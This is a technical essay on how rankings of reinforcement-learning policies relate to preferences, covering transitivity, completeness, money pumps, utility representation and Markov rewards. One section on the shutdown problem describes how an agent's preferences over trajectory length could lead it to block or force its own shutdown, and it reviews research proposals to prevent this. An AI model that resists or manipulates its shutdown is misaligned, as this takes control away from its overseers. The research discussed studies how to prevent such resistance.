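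Maximizing win probability is also a different objective from maximizing expected reward, even when a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise has an expected reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle response has an expected reward of 0.69, yet it wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against the first policy on average.

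More recent work tries to make the method stable and the preference models more accurate. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play may be unstable, adds a stabilizing step, proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, and applies the method to language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests preference models on artificial cycles, built by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. When the data also included one response that beat all the others, the models learned to recognize that response before they learned the cycle. An earlier type of model, limited to two dimensions, never learned the cycle.

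### How often are judgements cyclic?

The case for these methods depends partly on how common cycles are outside constructed examples. Most recent measurements are of language models judging other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two such judges compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Xu and colleagues counted the instructions on which a judge's verdicts on three models' answers were not transitive. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%.

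If coin flips decided the three comparisons, the verdicts would form a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo's failures were most common when the three models were about equally good. Some occurred even where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias can't fully explain them.

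These figures concern single instructions. A language model is a policy, and the ranking of policies depends on how they compare across all instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts across instructions, they found no cycles in the 1,140 possible triples of 20 models. Rare cycles appeared when they used only one judgement per comparison, with the two responses in random order. Leaderboards that measure every model against one baseline were still unreliable, since only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the baseline.

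Chawla and colleagues tested the preferences of seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly chose between pairs drawn from 50 items, on four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The test was stricter than transitivity. If a model prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 90% of the time. A model that chose A over C only 70% of the time would fail, even though its preferences would contain no cycle. With the wording of the question and the order of the options held fixed, every model failed on every task by more than chance would explain.

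Some failures were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several orderings, each transitive, like the votes of the three evaluators. A statistical model with several orderings often predicted the answers better than one with a single ordering, but in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, it fitted just one. It fitted nearly five orderings to one language model's answers about city populations, where only one order is correct, so the orderings can't all represent different values.

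If cycles are mistakes, it makes sense to remove them. *ELSPR* (2025) does this by filtering non-transitive judgements out of the data used to train judges. This is reasonable for comparisons of city populations, but for moral choices it could remove genuine disagreement along with the errors.

Munos and colleagues describe whether individual people have cyclic preferences as a long-standing research question, going back at least to Amos Tversky in 1969. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing the goals people express from how they behave when pursuing them. This distinction may account for an individual's lapses, but not for a majority cycle, in which no voter has made a mistake.

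## What does completeness require of a ranking of policies?

Completeness requires a judgement about every pair of policies, while transitivity constrains how judgements about different pairs fit together. Indifference between two policies counts as a judgement, but being unable to compare them doesn't. A single comparison can't distinguish these cases. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana. That person ranks neither fruit above the other, and neither does someone who can't compare them.

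### Indifference and incomparability

In the two-state example, let one reward function pay 0.2 for action 2 in state 1, and let another pay 0.2 for action 2 in state 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first gives an expected return of $p$ and the second gives $q$. Suppose Alice cares about both scores but has no rule for trading one off against the other. She can still use *Pareto dominance*, which ranks one policy at least as high as another if it does at least as well on every score:

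$$(p, q) \succeq (p', q') \iff p \ge p' \text{ and } q \ge q'.$$

In this environment, the preorder leaves 12 and 21 incomparable. Likewise, the policy (0.8, 0.2) does better on the first score and (0.2, 0.8) does better on the second, so neither is at least as good as the other. Policies that dominate (0.8, 0.2) make up 16% of the unit square's area, policies that it dominates make up another 16%, and policies incomparable with it make up the remaining 68%. Two policies drawn at random from the square are incomparable half the time. With ten states and a separate score for each, only one random pair in 512 would be comparable.

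Suppose Alice improves (0.8, 0.2) slightly on both scores, to (0.85, 0.25). The new policy dominates the old one but is still incomparable with (0.2, 0.8), because it scores higher on the first measure and lower on the second. If she had been indifferent between the original two, transitivity would have placed the improved policy above (0.2, 0.8). This is the *small-improvement test*. Any improvement breaks a tie, but a small one may leave incomparable policies incomparable. Incomparability also isn't transitive. Both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.85, 0.25) are incomparable with (0.2, 0.8), yet the second is better than the first, so incomparable policies don't form equivalence classes as tied policies do.

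Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls incomparability a *preferential gap* and stipulates that a gap, unlike a tie, remains after at least some small changes for the better or worse in one of the options. He argues that without this difference, distinguishing gaps from ties would have no practical content, because if every tie in a complete ranking became a gap and nothing else changed, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

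The test is less decisive when Alice doesn't know which rule produced the judgements. In the earlier example, she treated differences below 1 as noise, so she tied a return of 0 with 0.8, and 0.8 with 1.6, but ranked 1.6 above 0. Improving a policy from 0 to 1.6 therefore doesn't lift it above the policy with 0.8, even though her relation is complete, because the relation isn't transitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) argues more generally that the test shows incompleteness only to someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which the test and two variants of it reveal incompleteness. They suggest that this pattern, in which an improvement fails to break a tie, threatens rational choice only if the relation is complete.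 Which property fails matters less to a designer who needs a total preorder, because the pattern rules one out either way.

### The case against requiring completeness

The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Like the other axioms, it describes real people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as an ideal. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume completeness.

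One reason to doubt the axiom is that some values may have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether justice and mercy can be compared. (Chang herself argues that two items can be "on a par", which means comparable without either being better and without their being equal. The relation $\succeq$ has no separate place for this, so it treats parity as a gap.)

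Hesitation has more than one explanation, though. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, also by Gustafsson, considers someone who compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist and doesn't want to judge either at least as good as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, meaning that it is unsettled which preferences she has. A designer can reasonably ask Alice to think longer if she hasn't made up her mind about dust and noise. But if she has thought about it and the two are incomparable for her, pressing her for an answer will produce a number that doesn't represent anything she wants. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review further reasons for allowing incomplete preferences.

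A weaker objection is that nobody could compare infinitely many policies. Gustafsson answers that a calculator can add any two numbers on request without storing every sum. Completeness likewise requires only a way to compare any given pair of policies, such as the formula $J = 10p + 5q$.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent has to act even when its preferences don't determine what it should do. A single arbitrary choice between incomparable options does no harm, but several in a row can. Call the policy (0.8, 0.2) A and the policy (0.2, 0.8) B, and suppose Alice also cares about money. She prefers A to A minus a cent, but finds both incomparable with B. She owns A, and a trader offers her B for it, then offers her A minus a cent for B. Her preferences allow her to accept both trades, which leave her with A minus a cent when she could have kept A.

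Unlike the money pump against cycles, this one doesn't force Alice to lose. She could stop at B, having only exchanged one policy for another. Gustafsson constructs a sequence of four offers, in which trading ends once Alice accepts one. This sequence does force the loss if she follows a rule of caution, accepting an offer when refusing might leave her with something worse and can't leave her with anything she prefers.

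| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A minus 1 cent | A minus 2 cents, or B |
| Second | A minus 2 cents | B |
| Third | B | A, or B minus 1 cent |
| Fourth | B minus 1 cent | A |

The last column follows from reasoning backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either option because A and B minus a cent are incomparable. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B minus a cent, which is worse than B, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to B. Since she is cautious, she accepts B. The second offer is thus a choice between A minus two cents and B, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with A minus two cents, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to A minus one cent, so she pays the cent, even though she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

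Gustafsson derives the rule of caution from the case of two swaps. Knowingly giving up A for A minus a cent is irrational, so at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. He argues that the second can't be, because A is no longer available by then and only the options still open should guide a choice. So the first swap must be irrational, and its irrationality can't depend on what Alice does afterwards.

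The weak point is the premise that only the options still open matter. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, proposes a rule that doesn't rely on this premise. Among the plans still open to it, the agent discards any that are worse than another. It also discards any plan that is worse than an acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. After swapping A for B, Alice would refuse A minus a cent, because she remembers that she could have kept A. In Gustafsson's four-offer sequence, she would end up with A or B and never pay. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something strictly worse than what it could have had, even when chance plays a part, provided that its preferences stay the same and contain no cycles. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, because remembering past options only narrows the choices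 those preferences leave open.

Gustafsson would call the lost opportunity to keep A a sunk cost. But if Alice chooses a whole policy at the start, she can rule out losing the cent without settling what should count later. If her preferences have a gap, she can choose any of several policies to which she prefers no other, whereas if they formed a cycle, she would prefer some other policy to whichever she picked. The money pump therefore seems a poor reason to require a complete ranking of whole policies.

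The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. John Wentworth and David Lorell had defended the stronger claim in *Why not subagents* that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must maximize a utility function. One reply is that they considered only one decision rule, under which an agent refuses any trade that is worse according to one of its utility functions. An agent that owns A and follows this rule would refuse B, even if it could later trade B for an improved A. This fault lies in the rule, and Petersen's rule avoids it.

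Commenters on Petersen's post object that once the agent has settled on a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that this misdescribes what it would do next time. Suppose an agent is offered A, B and A⁺, an improved version of A, and might take either A⁺ or B. If it ranked A⁺ and B equally, it would prefer an improved B to A⁺ and always take it when offered both. If its preferences instead had a gap between A⁺ and B, it might still take A⁺.

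### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Petersen wrote partly to defend Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to address the *shutdown problem*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force their own shutdown, and that otherwise pursue their objectives effectively. Complete preferences over trajectories make it hard to stop an agent from blocking or forcing shutdown. An agent that prefers a long trajectory to a short one has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and an agent with the opposite preference has a reason to get it pressed. An agent that is indifferent between the two would prefer the long trajectory if it contained one extra coin. If the agent's preferences are incomplete and leave a gap between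 the two trajectories, it can still lack a preference after the coin is added.

As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains it, Thornley's condition allows an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to satisfy it in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button makes the game last longer. Their reward function discounts the reward for repeating a length, and is meant to make the agent choose at random among the available lengths while still performing well within each one.

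Incomparability alone doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that chose arbitrarily between letting people press the button and preventing them might settle on preventing them. Petersen accepts this and notes that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to rule it out. The designers can still have a complete ranking of policies under the proposal. The gaps are in the agent's preferences over trajectories, while the training reward gives each policy an expected return and so ranks them all. Cullen and colleagues want the policies at the top of that ranking to show no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

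### Filling the gaps or keeping them

A designer who has a partial ranking but needs a complete one can always fill the gaps. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total order, and similarly, every preorder extends to a total preorder that keeps all its strict preferences and ties. With finitely many policies, the designer can pick an incomparable pair, rank one policy above the other, add any comparisons that transitivity then requires, and repeat until every pair is compared. This can't create a contradiction, because the new ranking could only conflict with an existing comparison between the same two policies, and there wasn't one. For infinite sets, the proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that an extension exists but doesn't give a way to construct one.

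The theorem also doesn't determine which extension to choose. On the four corners of the square, Pareto dominance ranks 22 above both 12 and 21, and both of those above 11. There are three ways to complete this ranking, since 21 can go above 12, below it or level with it. On the whole square, any weighted sum $ap + bq$ with positive weights is an extension. It ranks (0.8, 0.2) above (0.2, 0.8) if $a > b$, below it if $a < b$, and level with it if $a = b$. Changing the weights from 1.01 and 1 to 1 and 1.01 therefore reverses the order of these two policies, and Pareto dominance gives no reason to prefer one pair of weights to the other. When Alice writes $J = 10p + 5q$, she makes action 2 worth twice as much in state 1 as in state 2, whether or not she has a view about their relative worth. If four policies are all incomparable with one another, each of the 75 total preorders on them is an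 extension.

Aumann's theory also used a single utility function, but with a weaker connection to preference. If A is better than B, then A has the higher utility, but a higher utility doesn't imply that A is better, so the utility function doesn't show which pairs are unranked. In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as the two expected returns do here.

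A set of utility functions can represent the gaps as well as the comparisons. In this approach, one option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees:

$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Here A and B are lotteries over outcomes, and $U$ is the set of functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists whenever the preference satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness and the outcomes form a compact metric space. (A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space.) The trajectories of a finite environment form such a space, so the theorem covers preferences over the trajectory lotteries that policies produce. Ordinary expected utility is the special case where $U$ contains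 a single function.

In the two-state example, $U$ can consist of the two discounted returns, whose averages are $p$ and $q$, and the formula then gives Pareto dominance. Adding the sum of the two returns to $U$ would not change the ranking, because a policy that does at least as well on both returns also does at least as well on their sum. Dubra and his co-authors show that $U$ is unique apart from redundancies of this sort.

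This representation adds no trade-offs that Alice didn't choose, but it may leave many policies undominated. In the full square, policy 22 dominates every other policy, so Alice can find the best policy despite the gaps in the ranking. If action 2 drained the battery and only policies with $p + q \le 1$ were feasible, every policy with $p + q = 1$ would be undominated. To rank these, Alice would need a rule for combining the scores, such as weights or an order of priority. With such a rule, several rewards can produce a total preorder.

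### When outcomes are comparable but policies are not

Two policies can be incomparable even when the preference over outcomes is complete. Under Bowling and colleagues' rule, as Abel and Ho describe it, the preference between two policies may oscillate for a long time, provided it eventually settles. It never settles for the two repeating patterns of actions described earlier, and the same can happen with rewards.

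Take an environment with three states: home, away and off. The agent starts at home. Going out earns 1, coming back earns −1, and the agent can then go out again. Its other option at home is to switch itself off, which earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. One policy always goes out and the other switches off at once. Without discounting, their running totals are:

| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
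|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch off | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy leads after every odd number of steps and the second after every even number, so the two are incomparable.

The two results in Bowling and his co-authors' appendix on undiscounted rewards don't cover this case. The first shows that a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually stays ahead, but here both averages are zero. The second compares policies with equal averages by the limits of their running totals, after subtracting the average reward at each step, but the first policy's total keeps switching between 1 and 0 and has no limit. Their main theorem isn't affected, because they apply the same rule to rewards as to preferences, so the goal and the reward leave the same pair of policies uncompared. They describe the rule as only one simple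 way to handle infinite sequences.

Other rules do compare the two policies, but they disagree about which is better:

| Rule | Always go out | Switch off | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.526 | 0.5 | Always go out |
| Long-run average of the running totals | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Lowest running total that keeps recurring | 0 | 0.5 | Switch off |

As with Szpilrajn's theorem, there are three ways to fill the gap, and Alice's preferences over finite histories don't determine which is right.

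Even with discounting, Bowling and colleagues' rule can leave two policies incomparable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always going out stays ahead of switching off from step 29 on. But if switching off earned 10/19 instead of 0.5, the two policies would have the same discounted return. The running total for always going out would alternate above and below 10/19 forever, by ever smaller amounts, so the policies would be incomparable under the rule. Ranking them by $J$ compares only the returns over whole infinite trajectories, so it would give a tie.

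## When can a ranking of policies be written as a single number per policy?

Any score that gives each policy a real number, such as expected return, produces a total preorder. Every total preorder on a finite set of policies can be written as such a score, but some rankings of randomized policies can't be.

### What a score represents

A score $J$ *represents* a ranking if, for every pair of policies,

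$$\pi_1 \succeq \pi_2 \iff J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_2).$$

This definition uses only the order of the scores. Cubing $J$ left the ranking of the square unchanged, and applying any other strictly increasing function to $J$ would too. Conversely, if two scores represent the same ranking, each is a strictly increasing function of the other, because they tie on the same pairs and order all other pairs the same way. Economists call such a score an *ordinal* utility function.

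### Finitely many policies

If there are finitely many policies, any ranking of them can be written as a single score per policy. One way is to score each policy by the number of policies it is at least as good as, including itself. The ranking $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$ then has the scores 4, 3, 3 and 1.

To see why this works, consider the two possible cases. If $\pi_1 \succeq \pi_2$, then by transitivity $\pi_1$ is at least as good as every policy that $\pi_2$ is at least as good as, so $\pi_1$'s count is at least as high. If $\pi_1 \succeq \pi_2$ fails, then $\pi_2 \succ \pi_1$ by completeness, so $\pi_2$'s count includes every policy in $\pi_1$'s count. It also includes $\pi_2$ itself, which $\pi_1$'s count does not, so $\pi_2$'s count is strictly higher.

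Transitivity and totality are both necessary. In the cycle $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$, every policy has a count of 2, so all three get the same score. Under Pareto dominance on the corners, 12 and 21 also both have a count of 2, although they are incomparable. All 75 total preorders on the corners have scores, and so does every total preorder on the deterministic policies of a finite environment.

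Counting fails when a policy can be at least as good as infinitely many others. If we can still list the policies as $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$, we can let the $k$-th policy count for $2^{-k}$ instead of 1. The total is then never more than 1, and the proof works as before because every policy has a positive weight. In the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean instead goes down the list and gives each new policy a number that ranks it correctly against the earlier ones. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers.

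This covers all policies $(p, q)$ with rational probabilities, because one can list the rational numbers. It doesn't cover the whole square.

### A ranking of the square with no score

The ranking by $p$, with $q$ only breaking ties, is

$$(p, q) \succeq (p', q') \iff p > p', \text{ or } p = p' \text{ and } q \ge q'.$$

This order is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. A weighted sum with a very large weight on $p$, such as $1000p + q$, can rank policies differently. It gives (0.0005, 0) a score of 0.5 and (0, 1) a score of 1, although the first policy has the higher $p$. A larger weight fails in the same way when the differences in $p$ are smaller.

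Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the square and the line have equally many points, but that no map from the square to the line preserves the lexicographic order. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of $p$ and $q$ can give every policy its own number, but it turns (0.50, 0.90) into 0.5900 and (0.51, 0.00) into 0.5010, which puts the two in the wrong order.

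Dean's proof that every score fails uses only two values of the second coordinate. Suppose that $J$ represents the ranking. For each $p$ from 0 to 1, the policy $(p, 1)$ ranks above $(p, 0)$, so $J(p, 1) > J(p, 0)$, and the two scores are the endpoints of an interval. If $p' > p$, then $(p', 0)$ ranks above $(p, 1)$, so the interval for $p'$ lies entirely above the interval for $p$. Therefore, no two of these intervals overlap.

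Each interval contains a rational number, so we can choose one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of $p$ get different rationals, and a list of the rationals would give a list of all the numbers from 0 to 1. Georg Cantor showed that no such list exists. Given any list of decimals, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 avoids trouble with decimals such as 0.4999…, which equals 0.5.) The new number is not on the list, so $J$ can't exist.

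A direct count also shows that only countably many intervals can fit on the line. They all lie between $J(0, 0)$ and $J(1, 1)$. If that distance is 1, at most 9 of them can be longer than 1/10, at most 99 can be longer than 1/100, and so on. Every interval has positive length, so continuing this way eventually lists them all.

The lexicographic ranking can't be written as a score because it would need a separate interval of scores for every value of $p$. Having infinitely many levels doesn't by itself rule out a score, since the ranking by $10p + 5q$ has a different indifference class for every number from 0 to 15. If $p$ could take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then $101p + q$ would represent the lexicographic ranking, even if $q$ could take any value from 0 to 1, because each step in $p$ would add 1.01 and $q$ can add at most 1.

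Subramani and colleagues use a similar argument to compare two of their formalisms. Functions from Policies to Reals lets the designer assign any real number to each policy. Generalised Outer Multi-Objective RL lets the designer specify several Markov rewards and choose any total preorder on the resulting lists of expected returns. In their environment, the agent passes through two states and then stays in a third forever. One reward gives 1 for a certain action in the first state, and another gives 1 for a certain action in the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two expected returns are $a$ and $0.99b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of taking those actions. Ranking policies by the first return and breaking ties by the second gives a lexicographic order, which Generalised Outer Multi-Objective RL can express but Functions from Policies to Reals cannot.

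They add that the choice of environment hardly matters, because the proof only needs the first return to take uncountably many values (too many to list), each compatible with at least two values of the second. The two-state example meets this condition with the rewards whose returns are $p$ and $q$. Therefore, none of their thirteen formalisms that score policies can express this ranking, however they compute the score.

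### Debreu's conditions

In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu worked out which preferences can be represented by numerical scores. Some of this work appeared in the book *Decision Processes*. The *Review of Thrall, Combs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes* mentions the lexicographic order of the plane as a complete ordering that cannot be represented this way.

A total preorder on policies has a score if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. A set $D$ of policies is *order-dense* if, whenever $\pi_1 \succ \pi_2$, some $d$ in $D$ satisfies $\pi_1 \succeq d \succeq \pi_2$. A set is *countable* if it is finite or its members can be listed in a sequence. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) describes this equivalence as well known, and *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) calls preorders with such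 a subset "Debreu separable".

Given a countable order-dense set $d_1, d_2, \dots$, one can construct the score by comparing each policy with every $d_k$. A policy gets 2 points if it ranks above $d_k$, 1 if it ties and 0 if it ranks below. Its score is the sum of these points, with the points from $d_k$ weighted by $2^{-k}$. Tied policies get the same score. If $\pi_1 \succ \pi_2$, then $\pi_1$ gets at least as many points as $\pi_2$ from every $d_k$, and because the set is order-dense, some $d_k$ satisfies $\pi_1 \succeq d_k \succeq \pi_2$. From this $d_k$, $\pi_1$ gets at least 1 point and $\pi_2$ gets at most 1. They can't both get exactly 1, because then they would tie with each other, so $\pi_1$ has the higher score.

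For the ranking by $10p + 5q$, the policies $(r, r)$ with rational $r$ form a countable order-dense set, because their returns are $15r$ and one of these lies between any two different returns. For the lexicographic ranking, an order-dense set must contain a policy between $(p, 1)$ and $(p, 0)$ for every $p$. Any such policy has the same $p$, so the set has at least one member for each value of $p$ and can't be countable.

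### Continuity

A score is *continuous* if small enough changes in a policy's probabilities make only small changes in its score. Under $J = 10p + 5q$, raising $p$ by 0.001 raises the score by 0.01. Expected return is continuous in every finite environment, because a small change in the probabilities has a small effect on any fixed number of early steps, and discounting makes later rewards contribute little to the return.

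A ranking can be continuous too. Take two sequences of policies, with $\pi_n$ approaching $\pi$ and $\pi'_n$ approaching $\pi'$. The ranking is continuous if

$$\pi_n \succeq \pi'_n \text{ for every } n \quad \text{implies} \quad \pi \succeq \pi'.$$

The lexicographic ranking fails this condition. Each policy $(1/2 + 1/n, 0)$ with $n \ge 2$ ranks above $(1/2, 1)$, but the limit of these policies, $(1/2, 0)$, ranks below $(1/2, 1)$.

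Any ranking with a continuous score is continuous, because if $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$, policies close enough to them keep that order. Conversely, every continuous total preorder on a *second countable* space has a continuous score, by Debreu's theorem as stated in *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024). A space is second countable if every open set is a union of sets from one countable collection of open sets. In a finite environment, a stationary policy is a finite list of probabilities, and the space of such lists is second countable. A ranking of these policies therefore has a continuous score exactly when the ranking is continuous.

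Dean proves that a score exists when the average of any two options is also an option, as it is with stationary policies. The main step is to show that if $x \succ y$, some policy ranks strictly between them. Suppose none does. Then the midpoint of $x$ and $y$ is either at least as good as $x$ or no better than $y$. Replace $x$ with the midpoint in the first case and $y$ in the second, and repeat. The two policies approach a common limit $z$, and continuity implies both $z \succeq x$ and $y \succeq z$, so $y \succeq x$, which contradicts $x \succ y$. Continuity also ensures that some policy with rational probabilities ranks strictly between $x$ and $y$, so the policies with rational probabilities form a countable order-dense set. Showing that the score can be made continuous takes more work.

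The condition on the space matters because continuity depends on which policies count as close. The 2024 paper gives the lexicographic square the *order topology*, in which the ranking itself determines which policies are close. In this topology, $(1/2 + 1/n, 0)$ doesn't approach $(1/2, 0)$, because every $(1/2, q)$ with $q > 0$ ranks between them. The lexicographic ranking is continuous in this topology but has no score, so the space can't be second countable. The theorem's conditions aren't necessary, however, since *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* gives an example of a continuous score on a space that is not second countable.

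Some rankings have a score but no continuous one. Suppose Alice wants the agent to take action 2 in state 1 at least once, and ranks policies by the probability that this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy chooses action 2 on each visit to state 1. The agent keeps returning to state 1, so Alice's score is 1 when $p > 0$ and 0 when $p = 0$. No continuous score gives the same ranking, because $(1/n, 0)$ ties with $(1, 0)$ for every $n$, while the limit $(0, 0)$ ranks below it. Since expected return is continuous, no Markov reward can produce this ranking. Linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "always", can express it directly. Subramani and colleagues use the same contrast between continuous and discontinuous scores to show that this logic can express some rankings that Markov rewards cannot.

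### Does the missing score matter?

It is natural to want some goals to take strict priority over others. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a safety requirement that comes before everything else, and a task where the agent should put reaching a goal ahead of saving time. Their "Safety First" condition describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Hausner showed in 1954 how lists of utilities, compared lexicographically, can represent such preferences.

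Taken literally, though, strict priority means that if $p$ measures safety and $q$ measures usefulness, an increase of one in a trillion in $p$ outweighs any loss of $q$. Two policies drawn at random from the square almost never have exactly the same $p$, so usefulness almost never affects how they compare. Usefulness matters mostly when many policies are exactly equally safe, as when several are perfectly safe. For instance, the best policy is still 22, because it has the highest $q$ among the policies with $p = 1$.

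Someone who says "safety first" may therefore accept a close substitute that has a score. The weighted sum $100p + q$ disagrees with strict priority on about one random pair of policies in 300, and only when their values of $p$ differ by less than 0.01. That difference may be negligible for dust but not for the risk of injuring someone. Alice could also set a threshold, ranking policies by $p$ until it reaches 0.99 and by $q$ alone after that. This ranking has a score, equal to $p$ below the threshold and $1 + q$ otherwise, although the score jumps at the threshold.

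A tolerance can break transitivity, as it did when Alice treated small differences in return as noise. If we compare two policies by $p$ when they differ by more than 0.01 on it, and by $q$ otherwise, then a policy with $(p, q)$ values (0, 1) beats one with (0.008, 0.5), which beats one with (0.016, 0), which beats the first. Rounding $p$ down to the nearest hundredth and using $q$ only to break ties restores transitivity, although a tiny difference in $p$ across a rounding boundary can still determine which policy ranks higher. The score $101\bar{p} + q$, where $\bar{p}$ is the rounded value, represents the resulting ranking.

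Computers also store numbers with finite precision. Subramani and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can't always distinguish numbers that are very close together, and they suggest comparing formalisms again with a limit on precision. With finite precision there are finitely many policies, so every ranking can be written as a score. That score may need more precision than the probabilities do. If $p$ and $q$ each take $2^{32}$ values, the lexicographic ranking puts $2^{64}$ policies in order without ties, so a 32-bit score can't represent it.

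Among finitely many policies, a weighted sum can also reproduce strict priority if the weight on $p$ is large enough for the smallest nonzero difference in $p$ to outweigh any difference in $q$. On the four corners, weighting $p$ twice as heavily as $q$ is enough, so $10p + 5q$ agrees with the lexicographic ranking there. But the smallest difference depends on the environment, so Alice can't choose one weight in advance that works in every environment, whereas the rule "safety first, then usefulness" needs no adjustment.

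The economist Michael Mandler shows that any preference, even one without a score, can be written as a series of yes-or-no criteria in order of priority, where the first criterion that separates two options decides between them. For the lexicographic ranking, the first criteria are $p \ge r_1$, $p \ge r_2$ and so on, where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ is a list of the rationals from 0 to 1. If two policies differ in $p$, a rational lies between the two values, so some criterion separates them, and the policy with the higher $p$ passes it. If they have the same $p$, a second list of criteria, which comes after the first, compares them by $q$ in the same way.

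If a single infinite list of criteria were enough, a policy's score could be the sum of $3^{-k}$ over every criterion $k$ it passes, since $3^{-k}$ is larger than the sum of all later terms. But the criteria for $q$ come after an infinite list, so their weights would have to be positive and smaller than every $3^{-k}$, and no such real number exists.

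## Which rankings can a Markov reward function express?

Some rankings can be represented by a continuous score but not by any Markov reward. In the two-state example, the score $1 - |p + q - 1|$ gives 1 to policies 12 and 21 and 0 to policies 11 and 22, and no Markov reward ranks the policies this way. Expected return is more restricted than a continuous score in general, because it must be a weighted sum of how often the agent makes each transition.

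### Counting visits

A policy's *occupancy measure* lists the expected number of times that the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s, a, s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, s_{t+1} = s').$$

In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount weights add up to 10, so each state gets 5 discounted visits. The policy $(p, q)$ takes action 2 on $5p$ of the visits to state 1 and action 1 on the other $5(1-p)$. The same holds for state 2, with $q$ in place of $p$. Each of these four numbers is split equally between the two next states, so the occupancy measure has eight entries, which add up to 10.

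Expected return is the average of a discounted sum of rewards. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can average the reward at each step separately and then add up the results. At step $t$, the average reward is the sum over all transitions of the transition's probability times its reward. Collecting the terms that belong to the same transition gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a,s'} \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, s_{t+1} = s')\, R(s,a,s') = \sum_{s,a,s'} R(s,a,s')\, d^\pi(s,a,s').$$

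The policy determines the visits and the reward function weights them, so $J$ is linear in the occupancy measure. The proofs in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and in Skalse and Abate both rely on this formula, with state-action pairs instead of full transitions.

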